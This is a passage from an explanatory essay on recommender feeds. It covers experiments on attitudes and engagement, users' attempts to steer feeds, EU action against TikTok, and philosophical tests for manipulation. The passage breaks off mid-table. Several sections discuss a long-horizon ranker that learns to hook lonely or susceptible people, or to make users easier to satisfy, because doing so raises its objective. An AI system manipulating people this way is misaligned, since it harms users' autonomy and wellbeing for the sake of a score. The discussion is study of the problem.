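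Critics later questioned what the chronological feed had been compared with. Around the start of November 2020, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims about the election. Bagchi and colleagues showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that these changes reduced the misinformation seen by the control group, who had stayed on the algorithmic feed. University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, puts the reduction in views of misinformation at 24 percent or more and says Facebook went back to its earlier practice in March 2021. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, an independent observer of the project, told the editor of *Science* that the researchers had not widely discussed the changes. Meta said it had been open about them.

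The criticism most weakens the finding that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed did, because for part of the study participants used a version of the algorithm that Meta had altered to reduce such content. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, but limits its scope. Replacing an unusually cautious algorithm had no detectable effect on attitudes, but replacing the ordinary one might have had a larger effect. The experiments on reshared and like-minded posts cannot settle whether it would have, because they took place in the same election season.

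The results from X suggest a different reason for caution, which would apply even if Meta had changed nothing. The Facebook and Instagram experiment only turned an algorithm off, and turning it off on X had no effect on attitudes either. If the algorithm's influence persists through the accounts people follow or the opinions they have already formed, turning it off will show no effect, however large that influence once was. Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving Facebook altogether, which also removes followed accounts, has sometimes had political effects. In a 2018 experiment, leaving reduced polarization. But leaving also removes friends' news, advertisements and the time spent on Facebook, so such studies cannot attribute the change to ranking.

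Results from one platform can't be assumed to hold on the other, because Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different owners, content and rankings. Nobody has published an experiment that turns Facebook's algorithm on for people who had never used it. The Meta results rule out large attitude changes from removing the algorithm for three months, but they don't show whether years of using it had already changed people's attitudes.

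### A slanted menu on an imitation of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and gave people a more slanted algorithm than they were used to. They built a website that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans in total.

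In the first three experiments, each person started with one video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. The researchers took the recommendations from YouTube and changed the mix. In the balanced version, two of the four recommended videos took the same side as the one the person had just watched, compared with three in the slanted version. People answered questions about the issue a week before the session and again straight after it. Sessions lasted about 23 minutes on average.

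The menu affected what people watched. When recommendations were slanted, liberals chose a mix of videos that was 6 percentage points more liberal, and conservatives chose one that was 12 points more conservative. But people choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points, because more videos from one side were on offer. These shifts therefore don't show any change in taste.

Attitudes hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were both in the third experiment, on the minimum wage. Slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 and shifted moderates whose first video had been conservative by 0.05 in the same direction.

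The fourth experiment tested the popular idea of a "rabbit hole", in which a feed serves more and more extreme material. Participants watched an assigned sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase in extremity made no detectable difference to their opinions. The side the videos took did have a modest effect on moderates, so the experiment could detect some persuasion. Liu and colleagues also found that real YouTube recommendations on these issues did not become more extreme from one video to the next, and were slightly more moderate after an extreme video.

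This is good evidence against the claim that a half-hour of one-sided recommendations radicalizes ordinary viewers. Liu and colleagues say it can't rule out effects over months or years, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Their site also didn't use a viewer's history, whereas a real feed adjusts to each response. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested rankings that changed with users' activity, using simulations and live experiments with hundreds of people, and reached the more pessimistic conclusion in its title.

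### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching an algorithm on or off changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one thing in an experiment on X during the 2024 American election campaign, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the experiment in 2025, but the figures that follow come from the 2024 preprint.

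Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For you" feed and reordered it within about three seconds. A language model scored every political post on eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working across party lines. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. These posts made up 10.6 percent of an average feed before the experiment.

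After three days with no changes, the extension altered some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts so far down that people saw 91 percent fewer of them than the control group. In a parallel experiment, it added extra hostile posts that agreed with the reader's politics, raising the hostility in the feed by 23 percent. In all, 1,256 people completed the study.

The day after the experiment ended, the researchers asked people how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The confidence intervals are wide, at 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the warmer group and 0.2 to 4.8 for the colder one. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years' growth in hostility between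 American parties. That comparison makes a small change sound large, because it leaves out whether the change would last as long.

In short surveys inside the feed, people also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale when hostile posts were scarce, and about 5 points more when they were plentiful. The final survey showed no significant difference in emotions, but it measured how often people had felt each emotion over the past week, so its results aren't directly comparable with those from the in-feed surveys.

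Most participants noticed no change in their feeds, so their answers are less likely to reflect what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautioned that the experiment ran during the most heated phase of an election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics, so effects at other times may be smaller.

These results are compatible with those of Gauthier and colleagues, who found that switching feeds had no effect on feelings about the other party. Removing nearly all hostile posts is a much stronger intervention than switching feeds, since the Twitter audit described earlier found that engagement ranking favored such posts only moderately. The algorithmic feed also adds entertainment, which might offset some of the hostility. Piccardi and colleagues therefore show that a ranking can change people's feelings, but they do not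 measure how much of the present hostility X's own ranking has caused.

### Films, ratings and tastes outside politics

Most of this research is about politics, although most of what people watch has nothing to do with it. Outside politics, there is good evidence on behaviour. For example, when Allcott and colleagues paid people to use their phones less, the habit weakened. Evidence on tastes is harder to interpret because a recommendation can change what a person chooses, or even how they rate it, without changing what they enjoy.

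One complication is anchoring, the tendency for a judgment to drift towards a number the person has just seen. In a 2003 experiment by Cosley and colleagues, people rated films they had already watched while the site displayed a predicted rating. When the researchers made the prediction too high or too low, people's ratings tended to shift in the same direction.

Suppose Hanna thought a film was worth three stars. The site displays a prediction of four, and she rates the film three and a half. The prediction was wrong by a full star, but the records show an error of only half a star. The records also overstate how much she likes such films, so the site recommends more of them. Her taste has not changed, though someone who had only her ratings would conclude that it had.

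Recommendations can also affect Hanna's choices in more ordinary ways, by showing her a film she hadn't heard of or by telling her that she would probably like one she had. *The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021) is a plan for a field experiment on MovieLens designed to separate these two effects. It contains predictions but no results.

For each member, the researchers take the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. They sort these into groups of three with similar predictions and randomly assign one film from each group to each of three sets. The site never shows or asks about films in the first set. It asks the member how much she expects to like films in the second set, and how sure she is, but doesn't recommend them. It also asks about some films in the third set, and it draws its eight "top picks" from that set, showing a predicted rating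 for each.

If members watch more films from the second set than from the first, drawing attention to a film is enough alone to increase viewing, which is the effect of discovery. If they watch still more from the third, recommending a film increases viewing further. Suppose a member watches 4 films from the first set, 6 from the second and 11 from the third. Discovery then accounts for 2 extra films and recommendation for another 5.

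Some of those 5 might be due to the top picks' prominent position rather than the information they convey. Aridor and colleagues therefore also plan to ask users about the same films before and after recommending them. If the recommendation works by informing users, their expectations should move towards the site's prediction and they should become more certain.

Information of this kind can change which of two films a person prefers without changing their taste in films. The design is less able to detect a change in taste. If a member watches a Korean thriller and then expects to enjoy other Korean thrillers more, she may have discovered a taste she already had or acquired a new one. Aridor and colleagues treat the change as learning, but her answers about expected enjoyment would look the same in either case.

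### How the experiments compare

The table lists the experiments that measured attitudes. Its last column shows when researchers took the final measurement, because that determines how much we can learn from a study about whether effects last.

| Study | Platform | Length | Sample | Outcome and effect | Final measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | X, 2023 | 7 weeks | About 1,200 | Policy and news attitudes 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; no change in feelings about the other party | While still on the assigned feed |
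| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | X, 2023 | 7 weeks | About 3,750 | No significant change in attitudes | While still on the assigned feed |
| Guess and colleagues, algorithm off | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | About 44,000 | Much less time on the platforms; no significant change in attitudes | During the study period |
| Liu and colleagues, slanted or more extreme videos | Imitation of YouTube, 2021–2024 | About 23 minutes | 8,883 | Viewing choices shifted; attitudes changed by 0.05 at most on a scale from 0 to 1 | Straight after viewing |
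| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer or more hostile posts | X, 2024 | 7 days | 1,256 | Feelings about the other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder out of 100 | One day after the change ended |

The effects on behaviour are the most consistent. People use an algorithmic feed more, and what they watch depends on what is on offer. Attitudes sometimes change slightly when a study adds something new to the feed or removes a specific kind of post. No study in the table followed participants for months after returning them to a common feed, so the evidence that attitudes stay changed is indirect.

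All these experiments also compare individuals in the same society. If a ranking changes what politicians say or what creators make, that change also affects the control group, and the comparison doesn't capture it. The total effect of a platform could be larger than any of these figures, or smaller if people influenced by different feeds counteract one another's changes.

### What a change of ends would look like

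None of these experiments included a question about what people want for its own sake. The closest was a question about which policies should have priority, and the answers are ambiguous. A person who moves inflation to the top of her list may have come to care less about the environment, or she may care about the same things as before but have read that prices are rising fast.

Hanna wanted to learn Portuguese to be close to her husband's family. If she has given it up after a year on the app, a researcher would have to distinguish three possible explanations. She may have learned that all his relatives speak good English, and so have an easier means to the same end. She may be spending her evenings on other videos and regretting it, which would be selective service. Or closeness to his family may have stopped mattering to her, and only in that case would her end itself have changed.

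To establish this, a study would have to ask participants about their ends separately from their plans for reaching them, both before the experiment and several months after everyone had returned to the same feed. It would have to check whether any difference between the groups disappears once both have the same facts. Since a passing enthusiasm isn't an end, it would also have to find out what participants would give up for an aim and ask them to think about their answers.

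By this standard, there is almost no evidence that feeds change people's ends, and only weak evidence that they don't. Party loyalty, probably the closest thing to a lasting commitment in these studies, did not change in a seven-week experiment on X. But Gauthier and colleagues note that such loyalties rarely change quickly for any reason. Many people have used feeds for more than a decade, far longer than the experiment lasted.

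The experiment on X suggests that the feed's effect on attitudes levels off instead of growing year after year, so it would also be wrong to estimate a decade's effect by multiplying the seven-week effect. People who had long used the algorithmic feed held views much like those of people who had just spent seven weeks on it. For example, 41 percent of both groups lacked a positive view of Zelensky. The two groups are not strictly comparable, however.

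### Whether any experiment found a learned incentive

These studies provide even less evidence about whether a system has learned to change people because doing so serves its objective. In two of them, the system could not learn from its effects on people, because Liu and colleagues fixed the mix of recommendations themselves and the extension that Piccardi and colleagues used followed a set rule.

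The rankers in the other two experiments did learn from users, but the researchers compared each with a chronological feed, so any effect they found could be a side effect of choosing posts that get an immediate response. In the experiment that found a conservative shift on X, the algorithm may have favored conservative activists because their posts drew many likes, or because of decisions by the company. The results give no evidence that it did so because conservative users are more profitable.

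The engagement figures don't establish an influence incentive either. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when Gauthier and colleagues turned the algorithm on, but the new feed was full of popular posts, so engagement could have risen just as much if nobody's opinions had changed.

Piccardi and colleagues altered people's feelings but found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reshares. People liked 5.5 percent of posts when hostile posts were more common, compared with 4.5 percent in the control group, and 4.2 percent when hostile posts were rare, compared with 5.0 percent. Both differences are consistent with hostile posts increasing engagement, but either could be chance. Even a clear difference would not have shown that changing people's feelings increased engagement, since people may respond more to hostile posts without having become more hostile themselves.

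The experiment on X would have been much more useful here if, after the seven weeks, the researchers had shown everyone the same posts for a while and recorded how much each group used the app. If the people who had been given the algorithmic feed still used the app more, the ranking would have changed them in a way that benefits the platform, and a long-horizon system would gain from doing it again.

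## How far users can steer a feed

In most of these experiments, researchers decided which feed people got, but ordinary users have more freedom. When Hanna's feed fills up with clips about hospital staffing, she can scroll past them, press a button to ask for fewer, complain in a review or delete the app.

The company has reason to notice when Hanna has had enough, because any sign of it helps the ranking model predict her more accurately. A clip she skips earns the company almost nothing, and if she moves to a rival app, it loses her altogether. Feeds ranked by engagement also bring people back more than unranked ones do, which would be odd if most users felt badly served. On this view, Hanna has at least as much influence over the feed as it has over her.

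This gives her real control only if she considers how her choices will affect her future slates, the system correctly infers what she wants from her actions, and she can leave without losing too much.

### Clicking with the next slate in mind

Suppose the app offers Hanna another axe restoration video, which would be worth 3 to her. She believes that if she watches it, the app will fill the next ten places with axe videos worth 1 each, and that if she skips it, the app will fill them with a mixture of videos worth 2 each. She expects a total of 13 (3 + 10) from watching and 20 from skipping, so she skips a video she would have enjoyed. She is looking ahead as a long-horizon system does, but for her own benefit.

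In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether people behave like this. They built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs, and recruited 750 people online, keeping 657 after excluding the rest for technical faults, inattention or extreme behaviour. Each person had two five-minute listening sessions. The player picked songs at random throughout, so any difference between groups had to come from what the researchers had told them.

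At the start, the researchers told half the participants that the software would recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that it was being used to study the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told a third of the participants that the software would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. They gave the rest no such information.

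People who were told that likes and dislikes counted used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time counted. The group told nothing fell in between, about three songs from each of the others. Expecting personal recommendations also led people to rate 3.6 more songs, skip 3 more within the first five seconds, and spend roughly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to tell the software more about themselves.

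Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that participants told about listening time pressed "like" less often, although their instructions never mentioned the button. This is only partly convincing, because telling people that one signal counts more suggests that the others count less. The effect of expecting recommendations is better evidence against this explanation, since those participants weren't told which signals mattered.

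One result fits poorly with the theory that people adjust their clicks to get better recommendations. If they do, information about which clicks count should matter most to those who expect recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this, which they call surprising. Participants may have carried over habits from Spotify, or some may have wanted to help the researchers whether or not they stood to gain.

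Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it on the platforms they normally use. About 47 percent clearly described doing so. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and its results varied with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also supplied examples of the behaviour, but the answers were specific. One person hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk. Others withhold a "like" from songs they enjoy, keep several YouTube accounts, or open links in a private window so that those visits don't affect their feed.

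The experiment shows that people try to steer. It could not show whether steering gets them better recommendations, because the songs were random. Cen and colleagues leave that question to later work.

### Why deliberate clicks are harder to read

When Hanna clicks only on what she enjoys, her clicks are evidence of what she enjoys. Once she starts clicking to change her feed, they also reflect her beliefs about how the software works, which may be wrong. The person who liked the Blink-182 song correctly signaled an interest in punk, but also gave the false impression that they enjoyed that song.

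This matters most when a company compares two rankings. Suppose Hanna's old feed showed her 30 language lessons a week, and she pressed "like" on the 9 she enjoyed. A new ranking shows her only 10 a week. She enjoys 3 of them but presses "like" on all 10, hoping to get more lessons. The company sees likes for lessons rise from 9 to 10 and keeps the new ranking, though she now enjoys a third as many lessons as before.

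Cen and colleagues describe this problem in general terms. Records collected under one ranking don't reliably show how people would behave under another, even if their tastes stay the same. More data of the same kind would not help, because the company still couldn't tell a "like" that means "I enjoyed this" from one that means "please change course". It would have to ask users, or give them a separate way to instruct the feed so that they no longer need to do it through what they watch.

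Deliberate clicking also takes effort, as it did for the listener who wanted calm music. It is easiest for people who know what they want and notice when they are not getting it. Hanna can't find the Portuguese course by skipping other items, because her feed has never shown it to her.

### Users who act together

Recommender systems predict what one person will like partly from what others have done, so people can also steer each other's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey in which 32 of 100 users of recommendation platforms had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence what other people would see. Some people do this in organised campaigns. On TikTok, for example, readers have encouraged one another to engage with books by marginalised authors, whom they believe the software suppresses.

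Fedorova and colleagues use game theory to work out when such campaigns succeed. In their model, the software cannot learn everyone's tastes in full, so it keeps the strongest patterns in the ratings and drops the rest. It may therefore miss a small group's unusual tastes entirely.

Suppose a book site has 900 readers who like only thrillers and 25 who like only poetry, and each reader rates the genre they like 1 and the other 0. The strength of a pattern is its "singular value", a quantity from linear algebra that here equals the square root of the number of readers who share the taste. The value is 30 for thrillers and 5 for poetry. If the software drops every pattern weaker than 8, it discards the poetry readers' taste and offers them thrillers.

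Now suppose 100 of the thriller readers start rating poetry too, giving it 0.9. The weaker pattern rises to about 9.8, so the software keeps it and recommends poetry to the poetry readers. The thriller readers still get thrillers because they rate those higher. If they had rated poetry at 0.5, the pattern would have reached about 6.9 and the campaign would have failed. The software would have misclassified them as poetry lovers if they had rated it above 1.

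Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign with real reading records from the website Goodreads, using a language model as the recommender. Readers with niche tastes got much better recommendations, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the simulated campaign included 80 percent of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books, a far larger share than most real campaigns could recruit.

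Users may intend these campaigns as protests, but in the model they also benefit the platform. A platform that aims for accurate recommendations gets more accurate ones, and one that aims for engagement gets more of it because participants interact with things they would otherwise have ignored. The campaigns work because users supply information about some people's tastes that the software lacked. They would not correct a feed whose software already has information about what people want on reflection but ranks something else higher because people watch it for longer.

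### Buttons and written instructions

Most feeds have a button marked "not interested" or something similar. On November 6, 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for large platforms, published preliminary findings on how well TikTok's version works. The Commission found that the button "may not be enough to change the content feed", according to an AFP report that Khaleej Times published as *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). The Commission's explanation, reported by the Czech broadcaster ČT24 in *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, is that the ranking puts viewing time ahead of a user's wish to see less of something.

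The simplified scoring formula from earlier, which adds 4 points for each minute of expected viewing, shows how this could happen. Suppose that pressing the button takes 1 point off every similar video, but the model predicts that Hanna will watch such a video for half a minute longer than the alternatives. The video then gains 2 points and loses 1, so it stays near the top and she sees no difference, even though the button worked as designed. She might even make things worse by staying on the clip while she looks for the button.

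The Commission's findings are not final, and TikTok can still contest them. They also cover only one app, and a company could easily give its button more weight.

Since 2025, some feeds have also accepted instructions in ordinary language. In principle, these could do much more than a button, which lets Hanna reject only what is already on her screen. She could ask for Portuguese lessons that the app has never shown her, or for no hospital news after ten at night. But a written request still depends on candidate generation and ranking. If candidate generation doesn't fetch the lessons, or if the request adds less to their score than viewing time adds to the scores of other items, her feed will stay roughly the same. People also tend to leave things out when they first describe what they want, as the interview study described earlier found.

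Users can't tell how much weight their instructions carry, because companies seldom publish the weights. *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by a working group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, calls on platforms to disclose these weights, along with the measures they use to judge the teams that design the feeds. It also proposes giving users easy-to-find settings and a choice of recommender systems.

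Even good controls have little effect if people don't use them. In a field experiment on Facebook, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman prompted users to choose again which news pages to follow. Their selections moved closer to their stated preferences, and the news they read outside Facebook changed too. They could have made the same changes at any time, but their old selections had persisted partly because nothing had led them to reconsider. This fits the evidence from X that a feed's influence can persist through the accounts people follow.

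### Feeds that ask users how they are doing

A company can also collect feedback itself and rank by it, which spares users the work of steering. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* describes a test on more than 10 million users of Facebook's short videos. When the ranking drew on survey answers, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent, and engagement rose by 5.2 percent.

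The ranking that users rated higher also increased their engagement, so Meta didn't have to choose between the two. The result suggests that engagement data alone had been missing things people like. It doesn't show what Meta would do if users rated a feed higher but used it less.

WIRED's *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better*, written by some of the researchers involved, describes the plan for a more ambitious study. Over three months, the team repeatedly surveys consenting Facebook users about their experiences on the platform, such as spending time with friends and getting good advice. It then builds a model of how the contents of each person's feed relate to their later answers. In a second round, the feed favors whatever the model predicts will lead to the best answers over time.

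The researchers negotiated unusual terms with Meta, which pays for the university side of the project but not for the outside researchers' time. They write key parts of the code themselves, and Meta can delay or alter the publication only for legitimate privacy and confidentiality reasons. If the project is halted, they may say publicly why. They had not run the experiment when the article appeared, and they do not seem to have published results since.

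There are reasons to expect modest effects. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which draws on the experience of several platforms, reports that ranking changes rarely move broad measures such as well-being or life satisfaction, even in large and long experiments. Facebook's 2018 change of weights, mentioned earlier, raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent. Changes with narrower aims, such as reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, have worked better.

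This could mean that ranking affects people's lives less than critics think. But a survey question about life satisfaction is a crude way to detect a bad half-hour each evening. In a separate commentary, KGI describes practical problems with surveys, including inconsistent answers and the risk of annoying people with frequent questions. It notes that companies often use surveys to gauge general sentiment rather than to optimize feeds directly.

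The Facebook design also leaves part of the choice to the researchers, who pick the questions participants answer. Hanna might care more about her Portuguese than about social support. Because the second round selects posts for their effect on later answers, it could in principle score well by making people easier to satisfy, as Drexler's advisor could.

### Why unhappy users stay

If nothing else works, Hanna can use the app less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user who does this to protect her opinions. After each recommendation, she compares her current opinion with her initial one. If the two are too far apart, she lowers her chance of clicking next time.

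Suppose her opinion starts at 0 and the feed keeps recommending articles at 1. With one choice of the model's settings, her first click moves her opinion to 0.4, and if she kept clicking every time, it would settle at 0.5. Each time she skips an article, her opinion falls to a third of what it was. If she tolerates a drift of up to 0.3 and halves her chance of clicking whenever her opinion drifts further, every click halves that chance. After ten clicks, it is below one in a thousand.

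So she keeps her opinion, but only by almost giving up the feed. The model also assumes that opinions drift back once people stop clicking, and that she remembers what she used to think and can tell how far she has moved. Someone whose opinions changed slowly might not remember or notice the change. In the full version of the model, friends who keep clicking still influence her, so the recommender can affect her even if she stops clicking entirely.

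Friends can also make it harder to leave an app. Suppose the nurses on Hanna's ward arrange shift swaps and evenings out on an app that most of them dislike. Hanna would want $50 to leave alone for a month, because she would miss these arrangements. But she would pay $10 for everyone to leave, because they would then make their arrangements some other way. Her colleagues feel the same, so they all keep using the app.

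The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a collective trap. To detect one, researchers have to ask how much money a person would accept to leave while others stay, and how much she would pay or accept for everyone to leave together. Economists often use the first amount to measure the value of a free service. That would put the app's value to Hanna at $50 a month, when its existence costs her $10 a month. Estimates of what platforms are worth to their users could be far too high if they rely on the first amount alone.

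The trap weakens the argument that people will leave a system that serves them badly. Hanna's continued use shows only that she is better off on the app than she would be as the one person who left. The company just has to keep the feed good enough that she prefers staying to leaving alone, which gets easier the more of her colleagues use the app. The pressure to serve users well is stronger for apps that people use mainly to watch strangers' videos, though even there a person may want to know what everyone is talking about.

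A chronological feed could trap people in the same way, and so could a ranking they liked, if they came to regret how much time they spent on it. But because people can be trapped, companies can't treat low departure rates as consent to their rankings.

### What European law requires

One person can't negotiate with a platform, and colleagues rarely leave together, so some governments have intervened. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of very large platforms the right to a version of each recommender system that does not use personal data to predict what a particular person will respond to (profiling).

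This lets Hanna turn off personalization without losing her contacts, but someone else still composes the alternative menu. A feed of the most popular videos in her country would satisfy the rule, and it would favor whatever holds the average viewer's attention. People also tend to stay with the default, as most participants in the experiment on X had done before it began.

More recently, the Commission has turned to the default itself, reaching the preliminary view in February 2026 that TikTok's design breaks the law, partly because endless scrolling can push people into what it calls "autopilot mode". TikTok called this "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July, the Commission told Meta to change the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram.

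The November findings on TikTok go further, because they concern how the app ranks videos. The Commission argues that the more someone interacts with videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed shows, and that this can harm minors and vulnerable adults. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials told journalists this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The Commission's suggested changes include relying more on what users explicitly ask for and no longer using viewing time to choose videos. These changes would set the weight of 4 in the formula above to zero and make Hanna's press of the button count.

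TikTok may now examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. As of November 6, it had imposed no fine in the investigation, which began in 2024, according to a Romanian news report, *TikTok, în vizorul Comisiei Europene pentru afectarea sănătății mintale a utilizatorilor*.

In the United States, the pressure has come through lawsuits over harm to young people. In September 2026, TikTok avoided a trial in Alabama by agreeing to pay the state at least $100 million and introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers. Because the case was settled, no court there decided whether the app's design had harmed anyone.

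## Telling unwanted influence from ordinary change, and training against it

The Commission's case against TikTok concerns people whose feeds lead them to more and more videos about sadness. But people also often change their minds because of something they saw, and are often glad to. A regulator who wants to forbid harmful influence, or an engineer who wants to train a system to avoid it, therefore needs a way to tell it from ordinary change.

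Suppose two of Hanna's colleagues use her app. Marek watches a beekeeping film the app offered him, joins a club, and still keeps bees two years later. Ines watches some clips about strangers' illnesses and ends up checking for new ones several times a night. The feed changed what both of them tend to choose, so measuring the size of the shift won't distinguish the two cases. Philosophers and computer scientists have looked at how the influence works, whether the person endorses the result, and how the person would have changed without the system.

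### Influence that depends on staying hidden

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting them. People usually do notice persuasion, which offers them reasons to weigh, and coercion, which takes away their other reasonable options. Manipulation can involve lying, or playing on a fear or a mental shortcut such as the tendency to follow the crowd.

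By this definition, a canteen does not manipulate diners by putting nutrition labels on its dishes, but it plausibly does by putting the healthy food at eye level, because the placement relies on a bias and works without their noticing. Susser and colleagues add that the benefit may justify the manipulation.

In their view, manipulation harms the process of deciding, whatever the outcome. It can lead people to pursue ends they haven't chosen, or to act for reasons that aren't their own. They imagine someone who loses a lifelong bad habit overnight and is happy about it, but also confused and suspicious about the cause. So Marek's pleasure in his bees doesn't settle whether the app manipulated him. Perhaps it offered him the film because he was having a lonely evening, when people like him are easy to hook. His case would then resemble one that Susser and colleagues condemn, in which a psychiatrist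 advertises to people who seem depressed, at the hours when they feel worst.

The definition is hard to apply to feeds because it requires intention. Perhaps nobody at the company wanted to exploit Marek's loneliness, and training kept whatever had raised the score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a substitute that doesn't depend on a system's inner workings. It treats a system as influencing something intentionally if the system has an incentive to do so and does it. A long-horizon ranker that learned to hook lonely people would meet this condition, but a myopic ranker that changed them as a side effect would not, even if Ines slept just as badly.

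Whether a feed's influence is hidden is also debatable. Most users know that software picks their videos, but Hanna can't find out what in her record put a particular clip at the top. Susser and colleagues argue that telling people they are targets isn't enough, because they also need to know who is influencing them, by what means and why. A general notice in the settings would not meet that standard.

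*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces people's autonomy has to test this empirically. If that is right, evidence that a feed works by hidden influence would be a reason to demand disclosure, but it would not by itself show that the feed reduces users' autonomy.

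### Influence that the person would not endorse

According to Brown, a feed goes wrong when it leads people to act against their second-order desires. Records of behaviour can't reveal these desires, as in the case of the reluctant lawyer. Brown's test easily separates the two colleagues, because Marek is glad to be someone who likes bees, while Ines wishes she didn't want the clips.

Brown also argues that recommendations can help people find out what they want. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, noticed that Netflix kept recommending her series with lesbian storylines and that Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". She came to realise she was bisexual. Brown compares this to learning about ourselves from a friend, who may notice things we miss when we introspect.

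The philosopher Casey Doyle thinks there is something wrong with listening to algorithms in this way. On Doyle's view, if a wristband labels you angry based on your tone of voice, you shouldn't simply accept the label, because it comes from generalisations about groups of people, whereas what you believe and intend is up to you. Brown replies that the recommendations led House to ask a question, which she answered herself rather than deferring to the software.

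A user can still be misled about why she sees certain posts. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes from this that she behaves like a conservative, and starts to limit contact with her conservative relatives. But the app may have picked the posts only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Telling her that "users like you" had engaged with the posts wouldn't help unless the app also specified whether "like you" referred to her behaviour or her address.

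Giving users more control may not help with this kind of discovery. If House had specified everything she wanted to hear, she would probably never have asked for the playlist. Brown suggests that an app could name the pattern it has found and ask whether the user wants more of it.

House's case shows that endorsement can't just mean agreement with what the person wanted beforehand, since she came to endorse a desire she had not yet formed. But if endorsement afterwards is enough, a system can pass the test by changing what people endorse. Suppose that after a year Ines decides that following strangers' illnesses is a form of compassion, and is proud of it. The feed would then pass the test. Brown could answer that second-order desires should fit a life in which the person flourishes, but an engineer can't tell from a log whether they do.

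### Change that would have happened anyway

A natural preference shift is how a person's preferences would have changed without the system's selection. Comparing actual changes with natural ones lets an engineer look for unwanted influence without deciding which tastes are good. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) starts from an ideal user who can see and take in everything available, and so controls how her own preferences develop. Nobody can collect data on such users, so the researchers instead use a feed that picks items at random.

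By this test, Marek's beekeeping is as suspicious as Ines's clips, because he might never have thought of it without the recommender. The test can also miss harm, since people pick up bad habits without a recommender too. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat a large departure from natural change as a reason to investigate, and accept that some of the shifts they flag will turn out to be harmless.

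### Which version of a person should judge

Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. To train the assistant, developers have to decide whether the earlier or the later Alice's ratings count. The paper compares eight ways of deciding, each giving a different training objective.

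An invented example shows how four of them differ. Over ten evenings, Hanna's app can show her Portuguese lessons, piano lessons or celebrity gossip. She dislikes gossip, but one evening of it would make her a fan. If she never watches any, she will lose interest in Portuguese after five evenings and take up the piano, whatever the app shows her. The different versions of Hanna would rate one evening of each as follows:

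| | Portuguese | Piano | Gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna today | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Hanna as a gossip fan | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Hanna from the sixth evening, without gossip | 1 | 4 | −2 |

The next table adds up the ratings that three possible feeds would get over the ten evenings.

| Whose ratings count | Gossip throughout | Portuguese throughout | Portuguese, then piano |
|---|---|---|---|
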